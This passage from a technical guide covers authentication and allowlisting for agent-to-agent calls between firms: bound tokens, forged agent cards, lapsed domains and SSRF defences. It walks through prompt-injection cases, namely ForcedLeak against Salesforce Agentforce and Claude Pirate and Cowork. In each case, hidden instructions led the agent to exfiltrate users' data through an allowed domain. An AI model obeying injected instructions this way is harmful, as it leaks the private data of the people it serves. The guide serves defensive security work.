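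The drawback is that a client needs a separate token for every service it calls. *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)* says that many organisations have found this too cumbersome. The extra work matters less between companies, since a buyer whose twelve hauliers each run their own login server needs twelve tokens anyway.

Audience restriction doesn't stop a thief from using a stolen token at the carrier, because the carrier is the token's intended audience. To prevent this, the carrier has to tie the token to a key that the thief doesn't have.

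### Certificate-bound tokens

If both companies already use mutual TLS, they can tie the token to the client certificate, as described in RFC 8705, the IETF's *OAuth 2.0 Mutual-TLS Client Authentication and Certificate-Bound Access Tokens*. The purchasing agent connects to the login server with its certificate, and the server puts a thumbprint of that certificate in the token. When the agent calls the carrier, it must use the same certificate.

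The thumbprint is a SHA-256 hash of the certificate's binary form, written in base64url without padding. The standard prints a sample certificate, which is 266 bytes long in binary. Its hash, in hexadecimal, is:

```text
0380ed2f626650c840b2f263e6d2b29fae12ab39ae5db32b25ad27efad72e6fd
```

In base64url, the same 32 bytes become 43 characters. If this were the buyer's certificate, the login server would add the following field to the sample token:

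```json
"cnf": {
  "x5t#S256": "A4DtL2JmUMhAsvJj5tKyn64SqzmuXbMrJa0n761y5v0"
}
```

When a request arrives, the carrier's software hashes the certificate from the TLS connection and compares the result with the thumbprint in the token. If a thief connects with a different certificate, the two won't match, and the carrier must answer with a 401. The thief can't change the thumbprint in the token without breaking the login server's signature, and can't use a copy of the buyer's certificate without its private key.

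The carrier has to reject tokens that contain no thumbprint. RFC 8705 lets the login server issue an unbound token to a client that connects over ordinary TLS, even if that client registered for bound tokens. A service that checks the thumbprint only when one is present will accept that token from anybody who presents it.

A renewed certificate has a new thumbprint, so the agent needs a new token after each renewal, even if the key stays the same. RFC 8705 defines the thumbprint as a hash of the whole certificate, although the IETF's later guidance describes it as a fingerprint of the public key. With ten-minute tokens, the extra request hardly matters.

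For this purpose, the carrier doesn't need to check who issued the certificate, so the buyer can use a self-signed one and avoid the shortage of public client certificates. The token identifies the buyer, and the certificate shows only that the caller is the one who obtained the token.

RFC 8705 doesn't define how a proxy that terminates TLS should pass on the client's certificate. The carrier can use the `Client-Cert` header, with the same precautions against forgery as before.

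### Proofs that pass through a proxy

DPoP puts the proof in an HTTP header, so it works through such a proxy and without any client certificate. The client creates a pair of keys and signs a small JWT for every request. The JWT's header contains the public key, and its body might look like this:

```json
{
  "jti": "7f1c0b52-2f0e-4c55-9a0e-6d1b8c3e90aa",
  "htm": "POST",
  "htu": "https://agents.carrier.example/a2a/message:send",
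  "iat": 1796374812,
  "ath": "(hash of the access token)"
}
```

The login server ties the token to the client's public key when issuing it. The freight agent then checks that the proof verifies with that key, that the method, URL and token hash match the request, and that the proof is recent. It can also remember each proof's unique identifier (`jti`) and reject any proof that reuses one. An impostor at evil.test who receives a token and proof can't use them at the carrier, because the proof contains the impostor's URL.

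The carrier may have to configure its software with the public URL, because a program behind a proxy often sees an internal address and would otherwise reject every proof.

Fett and colleagues designed DPoP proofs to cover only a request's method and URL, and to rely on TLS to protect the rest. This leaves a gap in A2A, where clients send quote requests and bookings to the same URL with the same method. Somebody who controls the carrier's proxy could intercept a quote request, replace its text with a booking, and forward it with the original proof, which would still be valid.

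HTTP message signatures, defined in RFC 9421, can close this gap. The client chooses which parts of the request to sign, and can include a hash of the body:

```text
Content-Digest: sha-256=:(hash of the body):
Signature-Input: sig1=("@method" "@authority" "@path"
    "content-digest" "authorization");keyid="buyer-purchasing"
Signature: sig1=:(signature):
```

The second header is one line in a real request. The `@authority` entry is the host name. Kasselman and colleagues warn that a similar entry, `@request-target`, normally covers only the path and query. A client that signs that entry and leaves out the host would let an impostor forward the signed request to the real carrier. The signature also needs a creation time or a one-time value to prevent replay. The carrier must require the signature to cover the entries the carrier depends on. Otherwise, an attacker might get the carrier to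 accept a signature that covers very little.

The carrier also has to know whose key it is and check that the token belongs to the same client. Any gateway that rewrites the body, for example to translate between A2A versions, will invalidate the signature.

Certificate-bound tokens are the simplest option for partners that already have mutual TLS all the way to the service. DPoP suits callers without certificates. Message signatures take more work but are worth it for valuable bookings that pass through somebody else's gateway.

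### If a thief has the token, the key or both

The table shows who could call the carrier as the buyer after a theft. "Private key" means the key the agent uses for mutual TLS. The agent logs in at the authorization server with a separate credential.

| Stolen | Bearer token alone | Mutual TLS alone | Mutual TLS with an unbound token | Certificate-bound token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token | the thief | nobody, as there is no token | another partner, but not an outsider | nobody |
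| Private key | nobody, as there is no client key | the thief | nobody | nobody |
| Both | the thief | the thief | the thief | the thief |

If a token isn't bound to a certificate, the carrier checks the two separately. A rival firm that is also a partner could steal the buyer's token, connect with its own certificate, and pass both checks. If the carrier can't issue bound tokens, it can still look up the partner from the certificate and compare it with the token's `client_id`. This stops other partners from using the token, but not another agent at the buyer's own company.

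The results in the private-key row apply only when the agent logs in with a separate credential. RFC 8705 also lets an agent log in with its certificate. If it does, somebody who steals the certificate's private key can obtain new tokens with that key alone.

A thief who has both the token and the key can use the token until it expires. Hardware that prevents copying the key helps, because the attacker can then use the key only while they have access to the agent's machine. An attacker who controls the agent itself can use the token and key without stealing them.

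### A false card can collect the client's secret

All these protections assume that the buyer's agent asks the right server for its token. A card can send it to the wrong one:

1. An attacker submits a false card for the carrier to a registry. The service URL is the real one, but the `tokenUrl` is `https://login-carrier.test/token`.
2. The purchasing agent checks the service URL and finds nothing wrong. It then takes the token address from the card and sends its identifier and secret there.
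3. The attacker logs in at the carrier's real server with the secret, and can keep doing so until somebody changes it.
4. The attacker's server returns one of the real tokens to the purchasing agent. The call succeeds, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

Some clients take these addresses from the card, including the one described in NVIDIA's *Agent-to-Agent (A2A) Authentication for NeMo Agent Toolkit*, which finds its OAuth endpoints there. A client like this is exposed unless something else confirms the address. Engineers at the data company Eon describe a partial defence in the Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production*. Their software checks every agent URL and token address for SSRF. Such a check normally blocks addresses inside the company's own network, so it would probably allow login-carrier.test.

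The remedy is to decide on the issuer in advance. When the carrier opens the account, the buyer stores the secret together with the issuer, `https://login.carrier.example`. OAuth servers can publish a metadata document at a fixed address under their issuer name, and the agent gets the token address from that document:

```python
def get_token(partner, scope):
    meta = fetch_json(metadata_url(partner.issuer))   # refuse redirects
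    if meta["issuer"] != partner.issuer:
        raise ValueError("metadata is for another issuer")
    return request_token(meta["token_endpoint"], partner.secret, scope)
```

The function never reads the card, so a false `tokenUrl` has no effect. The buyer may still want to compare `tokenUrl` with the address the function uses and stop if they differ, since a mismatch suggests that somebody has altered the card. The comparison should allow for the separate mutual TLS token address that some servers list in their metadata. If the carrier publishes no metadata, the buyer can store the token address instead.

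An agent can authenticate without sending a secret by signing a short statement, called a client assertion, with a private key. The assertion includes an audience so that only one server should accept it. *Updates to OAuth 2.0 Security Best Current Practice* (Würtele, Hosseyni and colleagues, 2026) describes how an attacker can still obtain a usable assertion. The attacker runs a login server that the client uses alongside an honest one, and lists the honest server's token address as its own. Many clients use the listed address as the audience. If such a client authenticates at one of the attacker's other endpoints, such as the one for cancelling tokens, the attacker receives an assertion that the honest server will accept.

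The attack works only if the client uses the same key and has the same client identifier at both servers. It fails if the client authenticates only at the token address, because the statement then goes to the honest server. Würtele and colleagues recommend validating the issuer and then using it as the statement's only audience. Using a separate key for each server also stops the attack.

The issuer and the token address must come from the same validated metadata. If the agent used the stored issuer as the audience but took the `tokenUrl` from a false card, it would send the attacker a statement that works at the real carrier.

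Mutual TLS is safer as a login method, because the agent's handshake signature is useless on any other connection.

A related attack affects agent platforms where employees approve access in a browser. Würtele and colleagues describe a malicious set of tools that steals the approval code an honest provider issued for a victim. The attacker then uses the code to link the victim's account to the attacker's own login on the platform. To prevent this, the platform has to record which provider and tools each approval was for, and keep those connections separate.

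### Calls that pass through several agents

So far, the token has identified only the purchasing agent. The carrier may also need to know that a manager called Maria asked for the booking. An A2A message has no field for her name. Its `role` field can contain `ROLE_USER`, but this only means that the message went from client to server.

Eon's engineers reported in August 2026 that they had run into this problem in production. Their assistant sends questions to other agents, and the right answer can depend on who is asking, because teams define terms such as "active customer" differently. Without the user's name, the receiving agent answers as a general service account. The engineers therefore put the user's name in the `context_id`, a field meant for grouping related messages, in the form `ADK/{app}/{user}/{session}`. The receiving agent extracts the name and reads the data with that user's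 token.

This works because Eon runs both agents, as the post says. Between companies, the field proves nothing, since any caller can write any name in it. A carrier might accept the buyer's word about which employee placed an order and record the name for the invoice, but it shouldn't grant extra permissions based on that name.

A token is a better place for the user, because the issuer signs it. Kasselman and colleagues put the user in `sub` and the agent in `client_id`. For longer chains, OAuth has token exchange, a published standard (RFC 8693) in which a program trades one token for another with a different audience or a narrower scope. The new token can record who is acting for whom. If the freight agent books storage for Maria's pallets, its token for the depot might contain:

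```json
{
  "iss": "https://login.depot.example",
  "aud": "https://agents.depot.example/a2a",
  "sub": "maria@buyer.example",
  "scope": "store",
  "act": {
    "sub": "carrier-freight",
    "act": { "sub": "buyer-purchasing" }
  }
}
```

The outer `act` identifies the agent making this call, and the inner one identifies the agent before it. Under RFC 8693, the inner entry is only a record, and the depot must not use it to decide what to allow.

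The carrier and the depot have different authorization servers, so one exchange isn't enough. With a method called identity chaining, the freight agent first trades its current token at the carrier's server for a signed grant addressed to the depot's server, then trades that grant at the depot's server for the token. The depot has to trust the carrier's server to identify Maria correctly, because an attacker who controlled that server could put any name in the grant. The depot can limit the damage by listing which users and permissions the carrier may vouch for.

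If the freight agent needs further authorisation during a task, it puts the task in the state `TASK_STATE_AUTH_REQUIRED`. This state doesn't authorise anything by itself. AGNTCY notes that the protocol doesn't define what an approval covers, how long it lasts or how to withdraw it. The two firms have to agree on these terms themselves. An approval for a storage fee shouldn't be valid for every later message in the same task.

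Some products pass the extra credential inside the A2A message, although the specification recommends sending it separately. MuleSoft documents a gateway policy that reads a second access token from the message body. The issuer should tie such a token to the agent that asked for it, so that other agents in the chain can't use it.

### What the IETF has agreed so far

Anyone can submit a draft to the IETF, so a draft's existence is weak evidence of support. If the file name begins with `draft-ietf-`, a working group has adopted the draft. Individual proposals usually have an author's name or initials in place of `ietf`. Both kinds expire after six months unless somebody updates them, and even an adopted draft can change.

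| Work | Purpose | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Certificate-bound tokens, DPoP, HTTP message signatures | tie a token or request to a key | published standards |
| Token exchange | trade one token for another | published standard |
| Identity chaining | carry identity between authorization servers | OAuth working group |
| Client ID Metadata Documents | identify a client by a web address | OAuth working group |
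| Würtele and colleagues | update OAuth's security advice | OAuth working group, July 2026 draft |
| WIMSE | give running programs identities and proofs | a working group with several documents |
| Kasselman and colleagues | apply existing standards to agents | individual draft, July 2026 |
| Trujillo's proposal | put agents' permissions in certificates | individual draft, August 2026 |

WIMSE (Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments) identifiers have the same general form as SPIFFE names, and a SPIFFE name can serve as one. The WIMSE group is also defining a token that contains a program's identity and public key, along with two ways for the program to prove it holds the matching private key. One uses a signed JWT similar to DPoP's, and the other uses HTTP message signatures.

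Client ID Metadata Documents could save companies a lot of set-up work. At present, somebody has to register each of the buyer's agents with each partner and manage the resulting secrets. Under the draft, the agent's identifier is an HTTPS address on the buyer's domain, where the carrier's login server finds the agent's public keys. AGNTCY reports that MCP's July 2026 authorization rules already recommend this method for clients with no prior registration. The carrier learns only that the caller controls a domain, so it still has to decide whether to do business with the domain's owner. Its login server also has to fetch an address that a stranger supplied, which creates another SSRF risk.

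The individual draft by Kasselman and colleagues defines no new protocol, so companies can follow much of its advice with published standards. Two partners can use certificate-bound tokens or DPoP now. If they also need to pass a user's identity between their systems, they should agree on which version of each document to implement.

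## Keeping a list of trusted domains

Certificates, signatures and tokens can establish that the buyer's agent has reached carrier.example, but somebody at the buyer's company must still decide whether to deal with carrier.example. An allowlist records those decisions. Before each call, the client looks up the other party's domain in the allowlist and doesn't make the call if the domain isn't listed.

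The allowlist check rejects an impostor at carrier-quotes.example, even though its certificate, domain match and signature are all valid, because nobody at the buyer has added that domain to the list.

The client should look up the domain in its trusted list before it fetches the card, since a stranger's URL may lead to a machine inside the buyer's own network. Once it has the card, the client should check every address in the card against the same list entry.

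### What an entry contains

An entry with nothing but a domain name lets the agent send anything to that domain. A more useful entry for the haulier might look like this:

```json
{
  "partner": "Carrier Haulage",
  "weCall": {
    "card": "https://carrier.example/.well-known/agent-card.json",
    "serviceHosts": ["agents.carrier.example"],
    "cardKeys": "https://keys.carrier.example/cards.json",
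    "serverCA": "sha256:5be0...",
    "tokenIssuer": "https://login.carrier.example",
    "skills": ["quote", "book"],
    "data": ["pallets", "postcodes", "collection date"]
  },
  "callsUs": {
    "identity": "updates.carrier.example",
    "identityCA": "sha256:5be0...",
    "may": ["post task updates"]
  },
  "owner": "freight-desk@buyer.example",
  "approved": "2026-12-01",
  "review": "2027-06-01"
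}
```

The `partner` field is only for people to read, and the software should never match on it. The host names are exact and in ASCII form. `cardKeys` is the only address from which the client accepts the carrier's signing keys, and `serverCA` is the fingerprint of the carrier's private CA. If the carrier has no private CA, the buyer can store a signing key instead of a key address. Unlike a key address on the carrier's domain, a stored key or CA still works as a check if somebody else gets control of that domain.

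Because A2A messages don't name the skill the caller wants, the buyer has to enforce the `skills` field in its own software. The purchasing agent's language model gets one function for requesting quotes and another for booking, and each function checks the entry before it sends anything. If the entry lists only `quote`, the booking function doesn't send the request.

The same functions can also limit what data the model can send. A quote function that accepts only a number of pallets, two postcodes and a date has no field for a customer's name. Some shipments need a free-text note about handling, and a filter on that note will catch account numbers more reliably than trade secrets.

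The owner should be someone who knows whether the company still uses the haulier, so the freight desk is a better choice than the IT department. People will ignore the review date unless missing it has a consequence. For example, the software could warn the owner two weeks ahead and suspend bookings if nobody renews the entry.

### The Trusted Shops design

Trusted Shops, a German company that certifies online shops, published a design for a smaller list in April. Its decision record, *ADR-009* (2026), describes the design and the options the designers rejected. Under the company's protocol, a web page can link to an authority that vouches for the business behind the page, and an AI agent has to work out whether that authority is genuine. The list therefore contains authorities, not the businesses an agent might deal with.

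Each entry has two fields: the authority's full domain and `jwksUrl`, the address of its public keys. The agent uses them as follows:

1. It compares the domain in the page's link with the list. Without an exact match, it drops the link before sending any request.
2. It takes the authority's keys only from the stored address, over HTTPS.
3. If a response carries a signature from a key that isn't in its copy of the file, it downloads the file again and rejects the response if the key is still missing.
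4. It downloads the file at least once an hour in any case, and treats any key that has disappeared as revoked.

The designers considered storing only the domain and working out the key address from it, but rejected this because an attacker who hijacked the domain's DNS could then supply false keys. If the stored key address is on a separate host, the attacker must compromise that host too. The separate host is optional, so an authority that keeps its keys on its main domain gains little from storing the address.

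They also considered storing fingerprints of the keys, which would be safer still, but judged this too fragile because every change of key would need an update to every agent. That makes sense for software on thousands of machines, but a buyer with twelve hauliers only has to edit one list, so it can store the fingerprints.

New lists reach agents through the vendor's ordinary software updates. Trusted Shops calls the resulting friction intentional because it keeps unauthorised authorities out. The friction also slows removal, so if an attacker takes over a whole authority, agents continue to trust it until they install an update. The record documents this risk and a second one, that any listed authority can vouch for any business because nothing ties a business to one authority.

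The design also doesn't specify what an agent should do when the hourly download fails. A server faces the same choice when it can't download a certificate revocation list. Entries also don't include permissions, data limits, an owner or a review date. A list of trading partners needs these details, although a list of one or two authorities can work without them.

### Exact names, subdomains and wildcards

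Some allowlists accept patterns as well as exact names. A pattern such as `*.carrier.example` saves work when the carrier adds a host, but the hosts it matches depend on the software. In a TLS certificate, the asterisk stands for one label. In a browser's content security policy, which lists the hosts a page may load content from, it stands for one or more labels. Neither covers `carrier.example` itself, though some proxies have a type of rule that does.

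| Host | Exact entry for agents.carrier.example | Wildcard, one label | Wildcard, any depth | Domain and all subdomains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| agents.carrier.example | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| trial.carrier.example | no | yes | yes | yes |
| eu.agents.carrier.example | no | no | yes | yes |
| carrier.example | no | no | no | yes |

An engineer who copies a pattern from one product to another may therefore allow more hosts than before or break a working call, so the pattern is worth testing with all four kinds of name.

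Exact entries are the right default for calls between companies. They stop matching when the carrier moves its agent to a new host, but somebody should ask the carrier what has changed at that point anyway. If a partner adds hosts every week, the buyer can allow a wildcard one level below a name that the partner reserves for agents, such as `*.agents.carrier.example`. This excludes the partner's other hosts, such as its newsletter server and old trial sites. The software should refuse any wildcard directly below a public suffix, because `*.co.uk` would match every company with a `.co.uk` domain.

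### Calls in the other direction

The carrier also needs a list of the callers it accepts. It has to check this list against an identity that the caller has proved with a certificate or a token, because anyone could type an accepted company's name in a message.

Outgoing and incoming calls need separate permissions. A buyer may want quotes from a carrier without giving that carrier's agents any access to its own systems. In the sample entry, the carrier may only post updates about tasks that the buyer started. A single field that marked carrier.example as "trusted" would lose that distinction.

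The carrier can list callers by domain if they identify themselves with Client ID Metadata Documents. Under the July specification (Model Context Protocol, 2026), the server checks that the caller's identifier matches the address of its metadata document, that the return address is listed in the document and that the document has a valid structure. A fourth check, whether the server's policy allows the domain, is optional. The Model Context Protocol proposal that introduced the method describes open servers, which accept any caller with an HTTPS identifier, and protected servers, which accept only trusted domains. A carrier that omits the fourth check is running an open server, perhaps unintentionally.

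### Who keeps the list

Only the buyer knows which hauliers it has contracts with, so it should keep the list of partners itself. Google sells Agent Gateway, a proxy that checks agents' outgoing requests against such a list. According to Google's tutorial, administrators register the permitted destinations, and the gateway denies requests from unregistered sources or to unregistered destinations. Administrators can also grant each agent access to particular entries. Google Cloud documents similar allow and deny rules for A2A agents in Gemini Enterprise, its workplace AI product, but the rules don't cover direct traffic between that product's own agents.

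The tutorial starts the gateway in a dry-run mode, which logs the requests it would have blocked but lets them through. This is a good way to find missing entries before they stop real work, as long as someone later switches the gateway to enforcement. Two of the tutorial's settings also need attention before that switch. One lets requests through if the policy service doesn't respond. The other gives every agent in the project access to the whole registry, so the purchasing agent and the invoice agent can reach the same partners.

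Some companies delegate the decision to a registry, and registries differ a great deal in what they check. *Key capabilities* describes an Amazon Web Services (AWS) registry that tests whether a card follows the A2A format. The customer's own curator then approves or rejects the record. If the customer turns on auto-approval, AWS moves each submitted record straight to "Approved". Google Cloud's *JSON schemas* also describes a format check, with a size limit of 10 KB. A forged card in the haulier's name would pass both format checks, so the value of these registries depends on the customer's curator.

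An approval can also go out of date. InfoQ (2026) reported that, according to one tester, any update to a record in the AWS registry returns it to draft, and someone then has to approve it again. InfoQ presents this as friction for teams that update their agents often. It is also useful protection, because if an attacker changes the service URL in an approved record, the record goes back to a person for approval.

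Public registries check the publisher's account more than the company behind it. The official MCP Registry verifies that publishers control the name they publish under, through a GitHub account, a DNS record or a file on a website. It leaves security scanning of the server's code to others. The DNS method proves control of a domain and its subdomains, while the website method proves control of the domain only, according to the project's documentation on pkg.go.dev. These checks stop a stranger from publishing under carrier.example, but the owner of carrier-quotes.example can still publish under that similar name.

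Model Context Protocol's *The MCP Registry Moderation Policy* tells users to assume "minimal-to-no moderation". The maintainers remove malware and spam but not servers with security vulnerabilities. They normally remove a server by marking it as deleted and leaving its description available, so a client that ignores the status field can still find it.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, reviews the software in its own directory more closely. Its policy requires developers to supply verified contact details, a test account and working examples, and to verify that they control every domain their software connects to. The policy provides for both initial and continuing reviews, but doesn't explain how Anthropic confirms that developers control those domains. It also excludes software that transfers money unless Anthropic agrees in writing, so a freight agent that takes payments might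 not qualify.

At the other extreme, API Evangelist (2026) built a registry from the cards that Lane's July survey found. A card can get into a registry like this simply because a program found it.

The buyer can use any of these registries to find candidates for its list. But the registries don't record whether the buyer has a contract, what data the contract covers or who at the buyer is responsible, so a registry entry shouldn't automatically become an allowlist entry.

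### When an allowed domain lapses

Platform vendors also ship lists of their own, with entries that customers never chose. One of those entries led to ForcedLeak, a vulnerability in Salesforce's agent platform, Agentforce. Noma Security, a company that specialises in AI security, reported it to Salesforce on 28 July 2025. The Hacker News (2025) covered the disclosure that September, and Nytro (2025), in *ForcedLeak*, reposted Noma's full account on a security forum. The attack worked like this:

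1. The attacker filled in a company's public sales-enquiry form and put instructions in the description field, which holds 42,000 characters.
2. An employee asked Agentforce to answer the enquiry.
3. The agent followed the attacker's instructions along with the employee's and collected the email addresses of other sales leads.
4. It added an image to its answer, with the addresses written into the image's URL.
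5. The request for the image carried the addresses to the attacker's server.

Salesforce's content security policy should have blocked the last step, because it allowed images from only 22 domain patterns. One of them was `*.my-salesforce-cms.com`. That domain had expired, and Noma bought it for $5.

Salesforce recovered the domain and began enforcing a list of trusted URLs for its agents. TechNadu's *Salesforce to Enforce Trusted URLs for Agentforce and Einstein AI* gave the start date as 8 September 2025 and noted that administrators had to add every external domain their agents needed. This fixes the vulnerability that Noma found, but each customer now has a list that can become outdated in the same way. The steps in Salesforce's *Add Trusted URLs for Agentforce Coworker (Beta)* have the administrator enter a name and a URL, but no owner or review date.

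A lapsed domain on a list of partners would be worse than one on a list of image hosts, as in ForcedLeak. If the haulier merges with a rival and lets carrier.example expire, a stranger can register it, get certificates for the domain and all its hosts, publish a card at the usual address, run a service at agents.carrier.example and put new keys at keys.carrier.example. Every name in the buyer's entry still matches. If the buyer's agent logs in with a secret, it sends the secret to the stranger's login server. Of the technical checks in the sample entry, only `serverCA` stops the call, because the stranger doesn't have the private key of the haulier's CA.

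The carrier faces the same risk with its callers. If the registration for buyer.example lapses, whoever registers the domain next can publish a metadata document there with new keys and call the carrier as the buyer.

A program can watch for this by querying RDAP, the standard lookup service for domain registrations. It can warn the entry's owner when a partner's domain is close to expiry, and suspend the entry if the domain's registration date is later than the entry's approval date, which suggests that the domain lapsed and someone registered it again. But a domain that changes hands in an ordinary sale keeps its old registration date, and some country registries don't publish the dates at all. The entry still needs a review date, since the freight desk would probably have heard about the merger.

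### When a subdomain is forgotten

An attacker can take control of a subdomain even while the partner's domain registration is still valid. If a forgotten name such as trial.carrier.example still points to a cancelled cloud service, the attacker can rent that service, pass a CA's web check and receive a genuine certificate for that name.

The attacker still has to get the buyer's agent to connect to the host. They could submit a card listing trial.carrier.example as the service URL to a registry, or change the address in the carrier's real card if they can edit it. The host passes a comparison of registrable domains, an allowlist entry for `*.carrier.example`, and a rule that accepts signing keys from anywhere on the carrier's domain. An exact allowlist entry for agents.carrier.example blocks the call.

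Exact entries fail when the forgotten host is itself on the list, which can happen if the carrier moves its agent and the buyer adds the new host without deleting the old one. Whoever updates an entry should therefore ask whether the old address is still in use. The carrier can prevent the problem by deleting the DNS record before it cancels the service.

The method a registry uses to verify publishers affects which names an attacker can publish under after taking over a subdomain. With the MCP Registry's website method, an attacker who has taken over trial.carrier.example can prove control of only that host. They could publish under its name, which some readers would mistake for the carrier's, but not under carrier.example.

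### When an allowed domain has many customers

A domain run by a trusted organisation can still be unsafe to allow if anyone can open an account there. The best-documented case involves Claude, which can write and run code in a sandbox, an isolated environment with limited access to files and the network. In October 2025, the sandbox's default network setting allowed connections only to a short list of domains, most of them sources of software packages. The first domain on the list was api.anthropic.com, which is used to access Anthropic's API.

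Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* showed how an attacker could use that entry. The attacker hid instructions in a document, along with a key to their own Anthropic account. When a user asked Claude to summarise the document, Claude followed the instructions, saved the user's private data to a file and uploaded it to the attacker's account. A single upload could carry 30 MB. Anthropic closed the report within an hour as out of scope, then reversed the decision five days later and blamed a process error.

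The following January, the same method worked against a second product, Anthropic's office-work agent Claude Cowork. Willison (2026), in *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*, noted that the security company PromptArmor had used it there. Claude Cowork also limited outgoing traffic to a list of domains.

Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* explains that the proxy let the upload through, as designed, because api.anthropic.com was on the list. Anthropic's engineers had regarded the list as a filter on destinations. They now prefer to treat each entry as a "capability grant", because it makes every function on that domain available to an attacker. They fixed this by adding a second proxy inside the agent's virtual machine. It passes requests to Anthropic's API only if they carry that machine's session token, so a request with an attacker's key fails.

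The general remedy is to list the account as well as the domain. For an agent on a hosting platform, that means entering the partner's exact host or path. Where the service identifies accounts by credential, the buyer's gateway can remove any credential the agent supplies and attach the right one.

Storage services, code-hosting sites and document-sharing services need this treatment, and they are common on real lists. The image list in ForcedLeak also contained `*.amazonaws.com`, where any Amazon customer can run a service, so an attacker might not have needed to buy the $5 domain. The sample URL in Salesforce's instructions for trusted URLs is docs.google.com, where anyone with a Google account can publish a document or a form.

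### The objection from open discovery

An allowlist limits an agent to firms that someone has already approved, so there is little point in searching public cards, and a new haulier with better prices can't win any work. Several current projects aim instead for open discovery. API Evangelist's *Agentic Resource Discovery (ARD)* describes a draft from May 2026 by three authors at Microsoft, Google and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Under the draft, companies publish a catalogue of their agents on their own domains and independent search services collect the catalogues, so nobody has to apply to a central registry.

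ARD and an allowlist can work together, because ARD covers only the search and leaves the call to protocols such as A2A. For example, an agent can search everywhere but send orders only to twelve approved firms. The disagreement is over what the agent may do with a firm it has just found.

Jimenez, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of AI Agent Discovery Mechanisms*, describe five situations with different levels of trust. They range from a set of agents that a vendor has chosen, through known partners and groups of companies with agreements, to a free search of the internet. One rule for all five would be too strict for some and too lax for others, which is the argument for tiers. The buyer might use these:

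| Tier | How a firm gets in | What the buyer's agent may do |
|---|---|---|
| Quarantine | its card passes the domain and format checks | ask for public prices, without credentials or customer data |
| Quotes | an employee confirms that the firm exists and owns the domain | send real shipment details |
| Bookings | the two firms sign a contract and exchange keys | book up to a set value |

Microsoft has tried something like the first tier. AdminDroid, an administration software company, describes a built-in "Quarantined" collection in Microsoft's agent registry as one of the ways the registry put new agents inside a trust boundary. Microsoft's own page describes collections as limits on which agents others can discover. According to Entra Diff's *Simplifying agent management with Agent 365*, Microsoft has since retired the collections page and replaced it with another product. Hiding an agent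 from search doesn't block a client that already has its URL, so the buyer also needs to enforce the quarantine where traffic leaves the buyer's network.

An unknown agent can do harm even when it receives no confidential data, because its reply may contain instructions. The language model that reads replies from quarantined agents shouldn't be able to make bookings or open customer records. Good behaviour in quarantine is weak evidence that an agent is trustworthy, since a fraudster can give honest quotes for a month. Promotion should depend on evidence from outside the exchange, such as a company register, proof of insurance or a call to a number that didn't come from the agent's card.

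Human approval works better for promoting a domain to the trusted list than for individual calls. In August 2025, Salesforce's *Security Advisories* announced that its agents would ask for confirmation before cancelling an order or resetting a password. But Anthropic found that users of its coding agent approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as the prompts added up. A buyer that adds one haulier a month can give each request proper attention. The request should show the domain in ASCII, its registration date and the data the agent wants to send, because the attacker may have written everything in the card.

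The objection is strongest for small purchases. If an agent wants one entry from a foreign company register for a few cents, an employee's review would cost far more than the purchase, and it is enough to cap spending and keep confidential data out of the request. In freight, a false haulier could drive away with twelve pallets of goods, and waiting a day for a phone call does much less harm than losing them.

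Industries with many small firms could share the work. Jimenez and colleagues give the example of a supply-chain consortium whose members' logistics agents can find one another without being visible to the public. *Evolution of AI Agent Registry Solutions* (Singh, Ehtesham and colleagues, 2025) reports that operators of AGNTCY's directory can use a fixed allowlist and mutual TLS to control which servers exchange data with theirs. A new haulier would go through one admission check for the consortium instead of one for each customer. Each customer would still need its own allowlist entry for each member it uses, because the consortium may include the customer's competitors, and membership doesn't determine who may see the customer's prices.

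## Making the connection go where the check said

An allowlist check applies to a name, but a network connection goes to a numerical address. After the buyer's software approves agents.carrier.example, it must still look up the address for that name, and the server that answers may redirect it elsewhere. The program may also contain another function that opens connections without checking the allowlist.

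Any of these gaps can lead to SSRF. The attacker usually picks an address that only machines behind the firewall, such as the victim's server, can reach. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* lists typical targets, such as admin pages on the internal network and databases on the same machine. Another is 169.254.169.254, where cloud providers run a metadata service that gives programs on a rented machine their cloud credentials.

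Clients are exposed as well as servers, because they accept addresses from parties they don't know. In MCP, a server's reply can give the client an address for finding login details. The security researcher felixbillieres found that MCP's TypeScript SDK fetched that address without comparing it with the server's own, then fetched a second address listed in the document it got back. An A2A client does something similar when it follows a token address, a key address or a link to a file.

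### When a name changes its address

Many programs try to prevent SSRF with a check like this:

```python
address = lookup(host)         # DNS lookup for the check
if is_private(address):
    raise Refused(host)
return http_get(url)           # the HTTP library looks the name up again
```

The check examines one address, but the last line may connect to another. In an attack called DNS rebinding, whoever runs the DNS server for evil.test can answer the check's lookup with a harmless public address and then, a moment later, answer the HTTP library's lookup with 192.168.1.1.

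PyPI's *ssrfguard*, the project page for a Python library that closes this gap, lists seven programs with the same bug in 2026 alone, including the agent frameworks crewAI and pydantic-ai. It quotes the advisory for mcp-atlassian, an MCP server for Atlassian's office software: "the guard validates an IP it then discards". Bishop Fox's *Otto Support* describes the original flaw as a lack of any validation, so the guard may have been added in an early attempt at a fix.

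HTTPS limits what rebinding can do. If evil.test is repointed to the buyer's internal database, the database can't present a certificate for evil.test, and a client that checks certificates closes the connection before sending its request. The attacker may still learn from the delay or the error message whether a machine exists at that address. Cloud metadata services generally use plain HTTP, so a client loses this protection if it accepts `http://` addresses or follows a redirect to one.

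A strict allowlist helps too, because the attacker must then control the DNS for a name on the list. They might do so by registering a lapsed domain or compromising a partner's DNS account. The address check matters most for an agent that contacts firms it has just found, since each of those firms controls its own DNS.

### The safe procedure

1. Parse the URL once, and use the parsed result from then on. Require HTTPS.
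2. Look up the host in the allowlist.
3. Resolve the name once and keep all the addresses in the answer.
4. Refuse the connection if any of them is private, loopback or link-local.
5. Connect to one of the addresses that passed, without another DNS lookup.
6. Check the server's certificate against the original host name.
7. Refuse redirects, or go back to step 1 for each one.

In code, steps 1 to 6 look roughly like this:

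```python
def open_connection(url, entry):
    target = parse(url)
    if target.scheme != "https" or target.host not in entry.hosts:
        raise Refused(url)
    addresses = resolve(target.host)
    if not addresses or not all(is_public(a) for a in addresses):
        raise Refused(url)
    sock = connect(addresses[0], target.port)       # an address, not a name
    return start_tls(sock, server_name=target.host)
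```

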